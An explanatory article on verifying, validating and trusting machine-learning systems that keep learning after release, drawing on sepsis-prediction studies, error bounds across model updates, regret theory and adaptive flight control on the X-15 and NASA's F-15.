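# Verifying, validating and trusting AI systems that keep learning after deployment

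## Systems that keep learning after release, and what it means to verify and validate them

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit a set of examples. For most products, the developer then freezes the parameters, tests the frozen model and releases it. An adaptive system keeps changing after release in response to the data, users or machines it encounters. For example, a flight controller re-tunes itself when a control surface jams, a hospital refits a risk model to its own patients, and a company retrains its coding model every few hours on what programmers did with the model's suggestions.

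Engineers use verification and validation to justify a release, and both were developed for products that do not change after testing.

### Two different checks

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, engineers show by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product satisfies each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. It calls for typical users and realistic, or at least simulated, conditions.

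A sepsis alarm illustrates the difference between verification and validation. Sepsis is organ failure that results from an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose the specification requires the software to compute a risk score from the patient's record every 20 minutes and to alert staff whenever the score reaches six. A test engineer can verify both requirements with invented patient records. But an alarm that meets them could still fail validation, because it might go off only after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

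Something similar happened with the Epic sepsis model, which the medical records company Epic Systems supplies to US hospitals. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested its first version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act, for instance by ordering a blood culture. With the same three sets of scores, the model flagged 79%, 38% and 20% of sepsis cases at the hospital's alert threshold.

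The likely reason is label leakage, as Kamran and colleagues call it. The model used medical records that included the orders doctors write once they suspect sepsis, so a high score partly reflected what the doctor already thought. Scores from earlier in a stay also rest on less data, so leakage may not explain the whole fall. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found the same weakness in two Houston-area emergency departments in 2023. Among the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

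On the same patients, this model would have met a specification requiring an AUROC above 0.8 over whole hospital stays but failed one requiring 0.8 before treatment. Some of what validation uncovers can therefore be added to the specification and verified, but someone first has to find out that the timing matters.

In machine learning, "validation" often has a second, narrower meaning, which is measuring a model on data held back from training. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, warn against confusing the two meanings. A good score on held-back data applies only to the model, while the user gets a whole system in a particular setting.

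### Who or what puts a change into effect

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper titled *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs at different times. The definition of "locked" needs a small change for current systems, because a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer one prompt in several ways even if its parameters have not changed. A locked model is better described as one whose parameters do not change in use, so that the same input gives the same output or the same distribution of outputs.

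The FDA paper also distinguishes learning from updating. Learning produces the changed behaviour, for example by adding new cases to the training data, and updating puts the new version into service. An update can follow weeks of testing or come immediately after learning.

In online learning, the system corrects its parameters from a stream of operational data, and each correction takes effect at once. The designers choose the update rule and any limits on it before release, and in operation the rule determines each correction. The classic case is adaptive flight control, which NASA flew on an F-15. A newer one is the digital twin, a computer model of a physical machine or process that is continually updated with sensor readings and guides how people or software run it. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making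 in Digital Twins*, point out that the online part of such a twin must finish its work while there is still time to act on the machine. When that time is a fraction of a second, no person can review an update before it takes effect.

Periodic retraining lets the developer decide whether to release each new version. The developer collects field data, trains the new version away from the live system and puts it through an update gate, the tests it must pass before it replaces the version in service. The developer sets these tests, though the gate may be only a script that compares two numbers. The FDA paper allowed for a "possibly fully automated" process in 2019.

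Local adaptation fits a system to one site or user, and the customer helps decide how. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) distinguishes customization, in which a site chooses one of several configurations the manufacturer has already validated, from localization, which retrains the model on local data. Setting the alert threshold at Michigan was customization, because Epic recommended a value between five and eight and the hospital's operations committee picked six.

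Epic's second version, released in 2022, also allows localization. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it at four US health systems. Each had fine-tuned it on its own past patients before using it, so the four were in effect running different models. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set its alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A threshold checked at one hospital is therefore a poor guide for another. No site ran the model without fine-tuning, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread comes from the fine-tuning and how much from the patients.

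A local model can also learn in the background while clinicians use a locked copy. *Software as a Medical Device*, a 2021 handbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes such a design. The user may choose the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and the model can be restored to an earlier state or to the factory defaults.

A system can also change while its model stays locked and keeps the same version number. Developers of AI agents often give a language model a store of notes, past cases or reusable procedures ("skills"), and software adds the relevant ones to the model's input. If a user makes the same request in March and again in June, the model may receive different text with it and may give a different answer. In many designs the agent writes the entries itself, and they take effect the next time the software retrieves them. In stricter designs,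 a user or administrator approves them first.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a delivery firm predicts how long a trip will take with a single parameter, w, the minutes per kilometre. For a trip of x kilometres the prediction is w·x. The firm releases the system with w = 2. After each trip the software compares the prediction with the actual time y and shifts w so as to reduce the squared error, ½(y − w·x)². The slope of that error with respect to w is −(y − w·x)·x, so a single gradient step, a small move against the slope, is

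new w = w + η·(y − w·x)·x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take η = 0.1 and two trips. Trip A covers 1 km in 3 minutes, trip B covers 2 km in 2 minutes.

If A comes first, the prediction is 2 minutes, which is 1 too few, and w rises to 2.1. For B the prediction is then 4.2 minutes, which is 2.2 too many, and w falls by 0.1 × 2.2 × 2 = 0.44, to 1.66. The reverse order ends somewhere else:

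| Trips since release | w after the first trip | w after the second trip | Prediction for 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.0 min |
| A, then B | 2.10 | 1.66 | 16.6 min |
| B, then A | 1.60 | 1.74 | 17.4 min |

Suppose the specification requires the prediction for a 10 km trip to be between 18 and 22 minutes. The released version passes, but after two trips the system fails, whichever trip comes first, even though nobody has changed the code. The recorded values affect the prediction even more than their order does. If the driver on trip A logs 30 minutes by mistake, that one entry raises w to 4.8 and the 10 km prediction to 48 minutes.

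A smaller learning rate reduces this problem. With η = 0.01, both orders give about 19.7 minutes, but the system would then need roughly ten times as many trips to follow a real change in traffic. Retraining offline removes the effect of order in this simple case, because the least-squares fit to the two trips is w = (1×3 + 2×2)/(1² + 2²) = 1.4 whichever came first. It does not correct the mistaken log entry. In a real model, with millions of parameters or more, a tester cannot see the damage by checking a single number, as one can here.

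### Why a locked model goes stale

People accept these difficulties because the world also changes after a locked model is released. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs, P(X), while the relation between those inputs and the correct answers, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a car stays the same, but the pixels differ. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that, as *Drift Happens* (2026) puts it, identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times. For the delivery firm, serving customers who live farther out causes covariate shift, and a lower speed limit causes concept drift.

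*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "concept drift" for both changes in P(Y|X), which it calls "real" drift, and covariate shift, which it calls "virtual" drift. The narrower sense, changes in P(Y|X) only, is more useful here because the two kinds of change appear in different data. Covariate shift appears in the inputs. After a new speed limit, the trip lengths look the same as they did the day before, but every prediction is wrong, and only the actual trip times reveal the change. In hospitals, the outcomes needed to detect such a change may take days to arrive. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what such a model tries to estimate.

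The pace of drift also matters. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes drift that happens in a single step, drift in which old and new conditions alternate for a while, and drift that changes conditions slightly at every step. Old conditions can also return, as snow does each winter, and a system that has fully adapted to summer roads then has to learn snowy ones from scratch.

IMDRF notes that a medical device's outputs can grow less accurate at one or more sites "even though the model(s) have not changed", because the patients or clinicians' habits have changed. FDA adds that, even without such a decline, continued learning could fit a system to the local population or a particular physician's preferences and improve it as cases accumulate.

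The sepsis model offers some limited support for this. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the old version scored an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. Even when measured against the moment clinicians first acted, the new version scored 0.80 to 0.90. But Epic also changed the type of algorithm and addressed earlier flaws in the method when it added local fine-tuning, so the comparison is good evidence for retiring a poor version but weak evidence for local learning. The results also depend on which scores are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got 0.86 for the new version when they took each patient's highest score before onset, and 0.62 when they counted every score. Hospitals have been slow to switch, and more than 100 organisations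 still ran the old version in August 2025, three years after the new one came out.

An adaptive model can also learn from the effects of its own output. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues included those orders in their definition of sepsis. A model retrained on such records would be learning partly from its own alerts. IMDRF asks manufacturers of adaptive models to remove such feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

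### Testing something that will not stay the same

NASA's procedure assumes a baseline of approved specifications and drawings that define the product, and verification applies to the product as defined there. An adaptive system changes after release and no longer matches its baseline. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, acknowledges that existing test procedures do not carry over directly to software that is "self-learning, adaptive", and makes "sufficient confidence" its central question. This leaves open what tests done before release still show about a system that has since changed.

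Myllyaho and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found several methods for continuing validation in service, such as failure monitors, redundant components that vote, and restrictions on inputs and outputs. Few of the papers reported using any of these methods.

Operators also form their own view of a system, whatever the tests show. Ostermayer and colleagues worry about alert fatigue, in which too many useless warnings make people pay less attention, and IMDRF lists dismissal by users among the risks of medical AI, alongside over-reliance. A nurse who has stopped trusting an alarm and learned to click it away will probably keep doing so after an update has fixed it.

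## Why a passed test does not cover the next version

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test trials without a mistake on Monday, then goes into service and keeps learning from new data. By Friday its parameters have changed. Whether Monday's result is evidence about Friday's model depends on how the two versions are related, and we cannot determine that from the trials alone.

### The argument

A test result applies to one version of a system and to the distribution of cases from which the testers drew their trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that a machine such as a self-driving car is safe, accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if the car drove them with the software version that the claim is about. For conventional software, the trend across past versions helps predict how the next one will perform, though each version still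 needs some road testing. For machine-learned components, according to the guide, using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough.

The next version of an adaptive system depends on data that do not exist on the day of the test. Even a tester at the delivery firm who knows the code, the update rule and the starting value of w cannot work out next week's w without next week's trips. Menzies and Pecheur (2004) therefore warn in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* that adaptation may make any earlier certification obsolete.

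The tester also cannot try every version that might arise. Even if the firm's trips came in only 100 kinds, ten trips could arrive in 100¹⁰ (10²⁰) different sequences, and the order affects w. Even software that does not learn has too many possible runs to test. Menzies and Pecheur give the example of Remote Agent, the AI software that NASA put in control of its Deep Space One probe. It had been through a year of testing and about 610 documented runs, but only 22 used all the flight software. In space it froze because two parts of the program were waiting for each other, under a timing that had never occurred in testing. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap for spacecraft that change their own functions far from Earth, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) expect learning and autonomy to make this problem much larger.

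The system's outputs can also alter the data it learns from. Suppose the delivery firm promises customers the predicted time, and drivers who are early wait round the corner until the parcel is due. If w is 4 and the true pace is 3 minutes per kilometre, every parcel arrives on time, the recorded error is zero, and the update rule leaves w at 4. Drivers cannot always speed up, so this loop preserves only estimates that are too long. With a sepsis alarm, a correct alert could look like a false alarm in the records because a doctor treated the patient early and the patient never met the criteria for sepsis. Retraining on such records would teach the model not to raise the alarm for similar patients. Archived test data do not include users' reactions to the new version, so testers also have to simulate the users to cover these loops.

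Evidence from testing one release therefore does not automatically apply to the next version. The next version may well be better, but someone has to test it again or supply a further premise that links it to the tested version. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that a full retest is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data that are no longer accessible.

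### How much carries over

For error rates, a short calculation supplies the missing premise. Suppose the delivery firm also has a model that reads the postcode on each parcel. Take any parcel that the new version misreads. Either the old version gives the same wrong answer, or the two versions disagree. So, for any given mix of parcels,

error of new version ≤ error of old version + share of parcels on which they disagree.

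*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the general form of this rule, the triangle inequality for classification error.

The old version's error was measured in the test, though, and the firm needs it for the field. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. The parcels that the old version misreads are one such set, so its error can rise by at most that distance. Putting the two steps together gives

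error of new version in the field ≤ error of old version in the test + disagreement in the field + total variation distance between test and field.

The distance here is between distributions of inputs together with their correct answers, so it covers both covariate shift and concept drift. Ben-David and colleagues treat the two separately and use a distance twice as large. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) states the joint version and shows that half of that distance is enough.

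If the old version's true error rate is p, it passes 1,000 independent trials with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%, so 1,000 trials without a failure put the error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. Drug-safety specialists approximate this bound as 3/n for n patients, which they call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, stresses that a side effect not seen in a trial may still exist. The rule also assumes that the trials are random draws, so it does not apply to a thousand parcels that an engineer picked by hand.

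Suppose the update changes 2% of the answers and conditions have shifted by 1%:

| What is running | Old error | Disagreement | Shift | Guaranteed error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version, test conditions | 0.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Tested version, new conditions | 0.3% | 0 | 1% | 1.3% |
| New version, test conditions | 0.3% | 2% | 0 | 2.3% |
| New version, new conditions | 0.3% | 2% | 1% | 3.3% |

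The guarantee is now eleven times weaker. The bound counts every changed answer as a new mistake, and under unchanged conditions most of them must be. When two versions disagree about a postcode, at least one is wrong, so if the old version errs on at most 0.3% of parcels, the new one must be wrong on at least 1.7% of parcels. Under those conditions, the update has made an excellent model worse. With the 1% shift, the old version could be wrong on up to 1.3% of parcels, and the new version's error lies between 0.7% and 3.3%. A model that starts with an error of 10% has more room to improve, because a 2% change could leave its error anywhere from 8% to 12%.

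Measuring how often two versions disagree requires no correct answers. The firm runs both versions on the same 10,000 parcels and compares the outputs. If they differ on 200, the true rate of disagreement is unlikely to be above about 2.25%. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) built this comparison into a tool for testing successive versions of a model, described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. By the standard formula, measuring one model's accuracy to within a percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes more than 46,000 labelled cases. If the new version differs from the old on no more than 10% of cases, people can measure the change in accuracy to the same precision by labelling only the cases where the two differ. That takes about 2,200 labels, or three hours' work at five seconds a label.

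Renggli and colleagues also show that a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. Once developers see whether a version passed, they can adjust the next one to the test. This feedback raises the number of labels needed to test 32 successive versions to the same precision from about 63,000 to 157,000. An automatic update gate that keeps trying versions until one passes has much the same effect.

The shift term is much harder to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues note that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions. The term also depends on the correct answers in the field, most of which the firm does not have, so concept drift can raise it unnoticed. The 1% in the table is therefore an assumption, and it will usually be the least reliable part of the calculation.

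The term can also be too strict. Suppose the only change is that handwritten labels rise from 1% of parcels to 2%. The total variation distance is 1%, so the simple bound allows the old version's error to rise from 0.3% to 1.3%. But no kind of parcel has become more than twice as common, so the error can at most double, to 0.6%. Siry and colleagues' refined bound accounts for this by multiplying the old error by a factor for cases that have become more common. It counts every case as an error only in the part of the field that this factor does not cover. The bound therefore rises far less when a familiar kind of case becomes more common than when a new kind appears.

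Several researchers have tried to replace the shift term with something measurable from unlabelled data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier bounds were too loose to be useful, while earlier estimates were right on average but far too low for many shifts. Their method trains a rival model to agree with the original on the old data and contradict it as often as possible on the new data. The extra disagreement on the new data replaces the shift term. The bound holds if the rival departs from the original model at least as much as the correct answers do, and they report that this is true "effectively 100% of the time" in practice. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that if training finds too weak a rival, the bound looks tight but may be false. A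 large enough concept drift can also make the method fail, because it uses no correct answers from the field.

Some reliability researchers start from beliefs about the change. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use an old system's failure record to assess a successor thought to be better. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does something similar for autonomous vehicles, using partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change are related. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the new version is no worse, and work out the most cautious conclusion compatible with that belief and the record. This lets more evidence carry over than the bound does, but someone has to justify the 90%. For a model that rewrote its own parameters overnight, it is hard to see what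 would justify that figure apart from measurements like the ones above.

All of this applies to a new version only once it exists, because the firm cannot measure the disagreement before then. The firm should compare each new version directly with the one it tested, rather than with the version just before it, because ten updates that each change 2% of the answers can together change 20%.

### Three objections

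Critics can reply that a locked model has the same problem, because the world changes around it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how far an unchanged autonomous vehicle's record from one season in a city supports a safety claim about another season there. The table partly supports the critics, because the tested version's guarantee also weakens, from 0.3% to 1.3%, when conditions shift, so even a locked model's release test should not be treated as permanent.

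Evidence from daily use accumulates for a locked model, but an adaptive model loses it with each update. Suppose staff check 100 postcode readings a day and find no mistakes for 30 days. For a locked model in steady conditions, that makes 3,000 trials and puts the error rate below 0.1%. If the model updates every night, each version has only 100 trials, which puts its error rate below about 3%. Despite this weaker guarantee, the adaptive model can perform better if it keeps up with a change that the locked one misses.

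Another objection is that many learners settle down, so engineers can wait and test the settled version. Some do, and Menzies and Pecheur recommend using learning curves to find out which. They trained the same decision-tree learner on growing shares of six data sets, 20 times each, with the examples in random order. On some data sets, accuracy rose and then levelled off. On one it still varied widely between runs, and on another it was below 40% even with all the available data.

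However, a model's behaviour can change even when its accuracy stays the same. Two versions that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases. The delivery firm's travel-time model also shows why it is hard for a model to settle while it keeps learning. If trips A and B alternate forever and the learning rate stays at 0.1, w never settles at the least-squares value of 1.4 but swings between 1.43 after each trip A and 1.26 after each trip B. The firm can stop the swings by shrinking the learning rate towards zero, but then the model can no longer follow a change in traffic and is effectively locked. Proofs of stability, which adaptive flight control relies on, can limit how far a model moves without stopping its learning altogether.

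The strongest objection is that engineers can verify the learning process instead of each version it produces. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define an update mechanism as safe if, for every possible new data set, the updated model's expected error on the original task stays below a set limit. This guarantee holds whatever data arrive later. A mechanism that never changes the model meets the definition trivially, so they look for the largest region of parameter values in which the limit provably holds. If an update leaves that region, they move it back inside.

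For the travel-time model, the region is easy to find. The specification allows 18 to 22 minutes for a 10 km trip, so w must stay between 1.8 and 2.2. The safeguard keeps w in that range whatever the drivers enter, so every version meets the specification. After trips A and B, the rule would set w to 1.66, and the safeguard raises it to 1.8. The mistaken log entry that previously raised w to 4.8 now raises it only to 2.2.

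Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each parameter of a neural network a lower and an upper limit and compute, layer by layer, the worst outputs that any combination within those limits could produce. They obtained useful guarantees on image recognition and on tasks such as classifying hate speech. But the computed bounds on the outputs get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers may have almost no room to change. In one image experiment, they trained the whole network on the first task and only its last layer after that. The guarantee also depends on a finite sample, so the worst error computed on that sample has to be below the maximum allowed error by a margin, which is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and proves safety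 for the task the system learned first.

A proof of this kind replaces two terms in the bound, the old error and the disagreement, with one fixed limit, but leaves the shift term in place. If roadworks raise the true pace to 3 minutes per kilometre, the travel-time model stays at 2.2, which is verified but now wrong. The method can guarantee that an update does no harm on the old task, but not that the model learns the new one well.

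Other proposals test the learning process instead of proving something about it. Ono and colleagues suggest checking whether a system is able to adapt, much as examiners qualify a pilot without trying every situation. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, propose evolving the test cases in competition with the system, since the tests may otherwise miss some of its behaviour. The firm could apply the first idea by simulating 1,000 whole deployments, each with its own random stream of trips. If every one ended with a version that passes, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such deployments end in a failing version. This bound would apply to real deployments only if the simulated trips, drivers and customers behaved like the real ones. Competing test cases are good at finding failures, but they give no failure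 rate for ordinary use because testers select them to be difficult.

### What "expected behaviour" can mean

Each of these tests needs a statement of what the system should do, which is not obvious for a system that keeps learning. The strictest choice is to fix the output. For example, the postcode reader must read a set of 500 reference labels correctly after every update. This is easy to check and suits cases where the right answer will never change, but the system could not learn if every output were fixed this way.

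A system can keep learning while its outputs are held within limits, such as the range of 18 to 22 minutes or a maximum dose for an infusion pump that adjusts to the patient. Engineers can enforce these limits on every output, even if they don't know how the system arrived at it. But it is hard to choose limits that remain sensible when conditions change.

Theorists of online learning usually promise something about the long run. Regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice, picked with hindsight:

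regret = (sum of the learner's losses) − (smallest sum of losses that any one fixed choice would have had).

For the travel-time model, the fixed choices are the possible values of w. If the values of w and the slopes of the error stay within known limits, the regret of a gradient learner with a suitable learning rate grows no faster than a constant times √T. The average regret per trip therefore shrinks towards zero. This holds for any sequence of trips, even one an opponent chose, which makes it a strong result for a system whose future data is unknown.

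A regret bound is still a poor safety guarantee. A learner that chooses delivery routes might have a loss of 1 for each late parcel and a regret of at most √T. Over 10,000 parcels, that allows 100 more late parcels than the best fixed route would have had, an average of 1%. At 100 parcels a day, the learner could match the best route for 99 days and then deliver every parcel late on the hundredth. If the parcels contain medicine, that day could harm patients despite the low average.

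Many regret bounds are weaker still, because they concern the expected regret, which is an average over all possible chance outcomes. Some learners pick one option at a time and see only that option's result. The best of these have an expected regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, but Fan and Glynn (2021) proved in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that such algorithms necessarily have a heavy tail of very bad runs. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) gives the probability that regret grows in proportion to T as at least of the order of 1/T.

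A bad run involves another feedback loop. The best route has a few unlucky days at the start, so the learner rates it as poor, hardly ever tries it again, and collects too little data to correct the mistake. Over 10,000 rounds, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing about 10,000 adds only about 1 to the expected regret, so tuning an algorithm for the average does little to prevent such a loss. A company with 10,000 such devices in the field should expect roughly one to go wrong this way. Fan and Glynn show that more exploration, meaning more frequent trials of options that look worse, makes the tail lighter. They also show that even a slightly wrong assumption about the data can make regret grow much faster than the usual theory suggests.

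Regret is also relative to the options available. If snow blocks every route, every parcel arrives late but the learner's regret is zero. A safety requirement therefore needs a limit on each output or each day, even when average regret is bounded.

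## Limiting what the learner can do: adaptive flight control

If a tail surface jams in flight, the controls have to adjust within seconds, before any engineer can test the new settings. Aircraft designers have worked on this problem since the 1950s. They try to prove that the learning rule keeps errors within bounds whatever happens, and they restrict the commands that the learner can send to the aircraft.

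### A proof about the learning rule

An adaptive flight controller compares the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, a set of equations for an aircraft that handles well. Suppose the pilot moves the stick by x, and the aircraft turns too fast by an amount e because damage has changed how it flies. The controller adds a correction w·x to its command, and an adaptation law changes the weight w:

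rate of change of w = −G·e·x

The adaptation gain G sets the speed of learning. The update rule is nearly the same as the delivery firm's, except that w changes continuously instead of once per trip.

Some value w* would cancel the damage exactly, but nobody knows it. In the simplest case, the error changes at the rate −k·e + (w − w*)·x. The ordinary controller shrinks the error at a rate set by k, while the wrong weight keeps adding to it. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in the 1890s how to prove stability without solving such equations. The engineer looks for a single quantity, similar to energy, that is zero only in the desired state and can never rise. Here it is

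V = ½e² + (w − w*)²/(2G)

The first term changes at the rate −k·e² + e·(w − w*)·x and the second at the rate −e·(w − w*)·x. The parts that contain w* cancel, so V changes at the rate −k·e², which is never positive.

So neither the error nor the weight can grow without bound, whatever the pilot does with the stick. If w is wrong by 1 when the damage occurs and the error is still zero, V starts at 1/(2G) and the error can never exceed 1/√G, which is 0.5 for G = 4 and 0.1 for G = 100. The proof does not depend on knowing w* or what broke.

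But it does not guarantee that w ever reaches w*. If the pilot holds the stick still, x is zero and the weight does not change. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues distinguish stability, in which a system that starts near the desired state stays near it, from asymptotic stability, in which the system also returns to that state.

### Where the proof stops applying

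The formula assumes that every correction acts at once. Under that assumption, a higher gain always means a smaller error, which gives designers a reason to make the system learn fast. When NASA tested its adaptive controllers on a modified F-15 fighter, however, the neural networks ran on a separate computer. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, gives the delay between the networks and the flight computer as four to five frames of 12.5 milliseconds each.

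For example, suppose a controller subtracts a fixed multiple of the error it sees in every frame. Without delay, the error dies out for any multiple below 2, but with a delay of four frames, the multiple must be below about 0.35. Above that, the corrections come so late that they cause a growing oscillation.

The equation for e also leaves out the bending of the airframe. The F-15 project's early controller had a high gain and coped very well with simulated failures, but it risked exciting vibrations in the structure. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that lowering the gain to avoid this made failures much harder to handle.

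Actuators have limits too. Once a control surface has reached the end of its travel or its top speed, a stronger command has no further effect. The error persists, so a simple adaptation law keeps changing the weight.

Saturation of this kind contributed to the loss of an X-15, a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller that raised its own gain until the control surfaces were on the verge of oscillating. On 15 November 1967 this aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its climb, went into a spin at about Mach 5 and broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

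An electrical disturbance had degraded the controls, and the accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The adaptive controller did not start the accident, but it removed any remaining chance of recovery. As the aircraft came out of the spin, the controller began a sustained oscillation in pitch, and its gain did not fall as the air grew denser. In their presentation, Burken and colleagues attribute the later decline in adaptive control research to this crash.

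### Making a claim about a learner

*Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (Mili, Jiang and colleagues, 2004) argued that traditional testing and proof rest on assumptions that do not hold for online learners. It proposed a framework for reasoning about the learner instead of one function it has learned. The framework uses refinement calculus, a branch of programming theory in which a program refines a specification if it does at least what the specification demands. Unlike claims about a finished program, useful claims about a learner hold for every function the permitted data could produce. The delivery firm's safeguard on w supports such a claim, because every version it permits refines the requirement for a 10 km trip.

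Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, write the result of any verification method in one form:

P(S ≥ R | A) = p

Here p is the probability that system S satisfies specification R, given assumptions A. For the Lyapunov argument, R is "the error and the weights stay bounded", A includes the assumptions that corrections are instant and actuators never saturate, and p is 1. If corrections are delayed, A is false and the result no longer applies. R is also a modest requirement, since an aircraft can meet it and still be unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

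The notation can also be used to combine results. If a system meets each of two specifications with probability 0.99, it meets both with probability of about 0.98, provided the two events are independent. For a learner they often won't be, because one bad stretch of data can make it fail both. Sheldon and Mili left the task of fitting existing methods for adaptive systems into their scheme to later work, so the scheme is mainly a way of keeping the assumptions visible.

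### The F-15 network that only watched

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested these ideas in flight. One of its aims was to gain flight experience for developing ways to verify and validate flight-critical neural networks (Burken and Larson, 2009, *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*).

The first-generation system learned a description of the aircraft in the form of its stability and control derivatives, which measure effects such as how strongly the nose pitches up or down for each degree of change in the angle at which the wing meets the air. A locked network supplied standard values for these derivatives. Other software estimated corrections from flight data, and an online network learned the corrections that passed a set of confidence tests. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight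 Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the aircraft flew with this system in open loop in the summer of 2003. The system recorded the corrections and sent them to the control room but did not pass them to the controller.

The locked network's training data described square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. The team noticed the error only after the 1999 flights and left it in to test whether the learning software would find it.

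The method worked, at least in part. During a 15-second manoeuvre that moved all the control surfaces at different frequencies, one correction first passed the confidence tests after about four seconds. For the derivative that was furthest off, two manoeuvres gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the standard value. For another, the corrections were much less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. In a simulator, the corrections improved the predicted handling in pitch from Level 2 (flyable with extra effort) to Level 1 (satisfactory). The team had cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13 because a pilot's normal inputs move several surfaces together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

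Open-loop flights are a safe way to check what a network learns, but they cannot show what happens when a wrong correction changes the flight and therefore the data the network learns from next.

### Limits around the second network

The second-generation system, Gen-2, had three networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, which added commands to those of the ordinary controller whenever the aircraft departed from the reference model. It did not estimate derivatives. The designers had a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. They did not rely on the proof alone, because the software was experimental and ran on a single computer without a backup.

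They capped the size of the networks' weights. They gave the learning rule a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignores, so that the networks would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. A separate monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional controls if its speed, height, attitude or acceleration left a permitted range.

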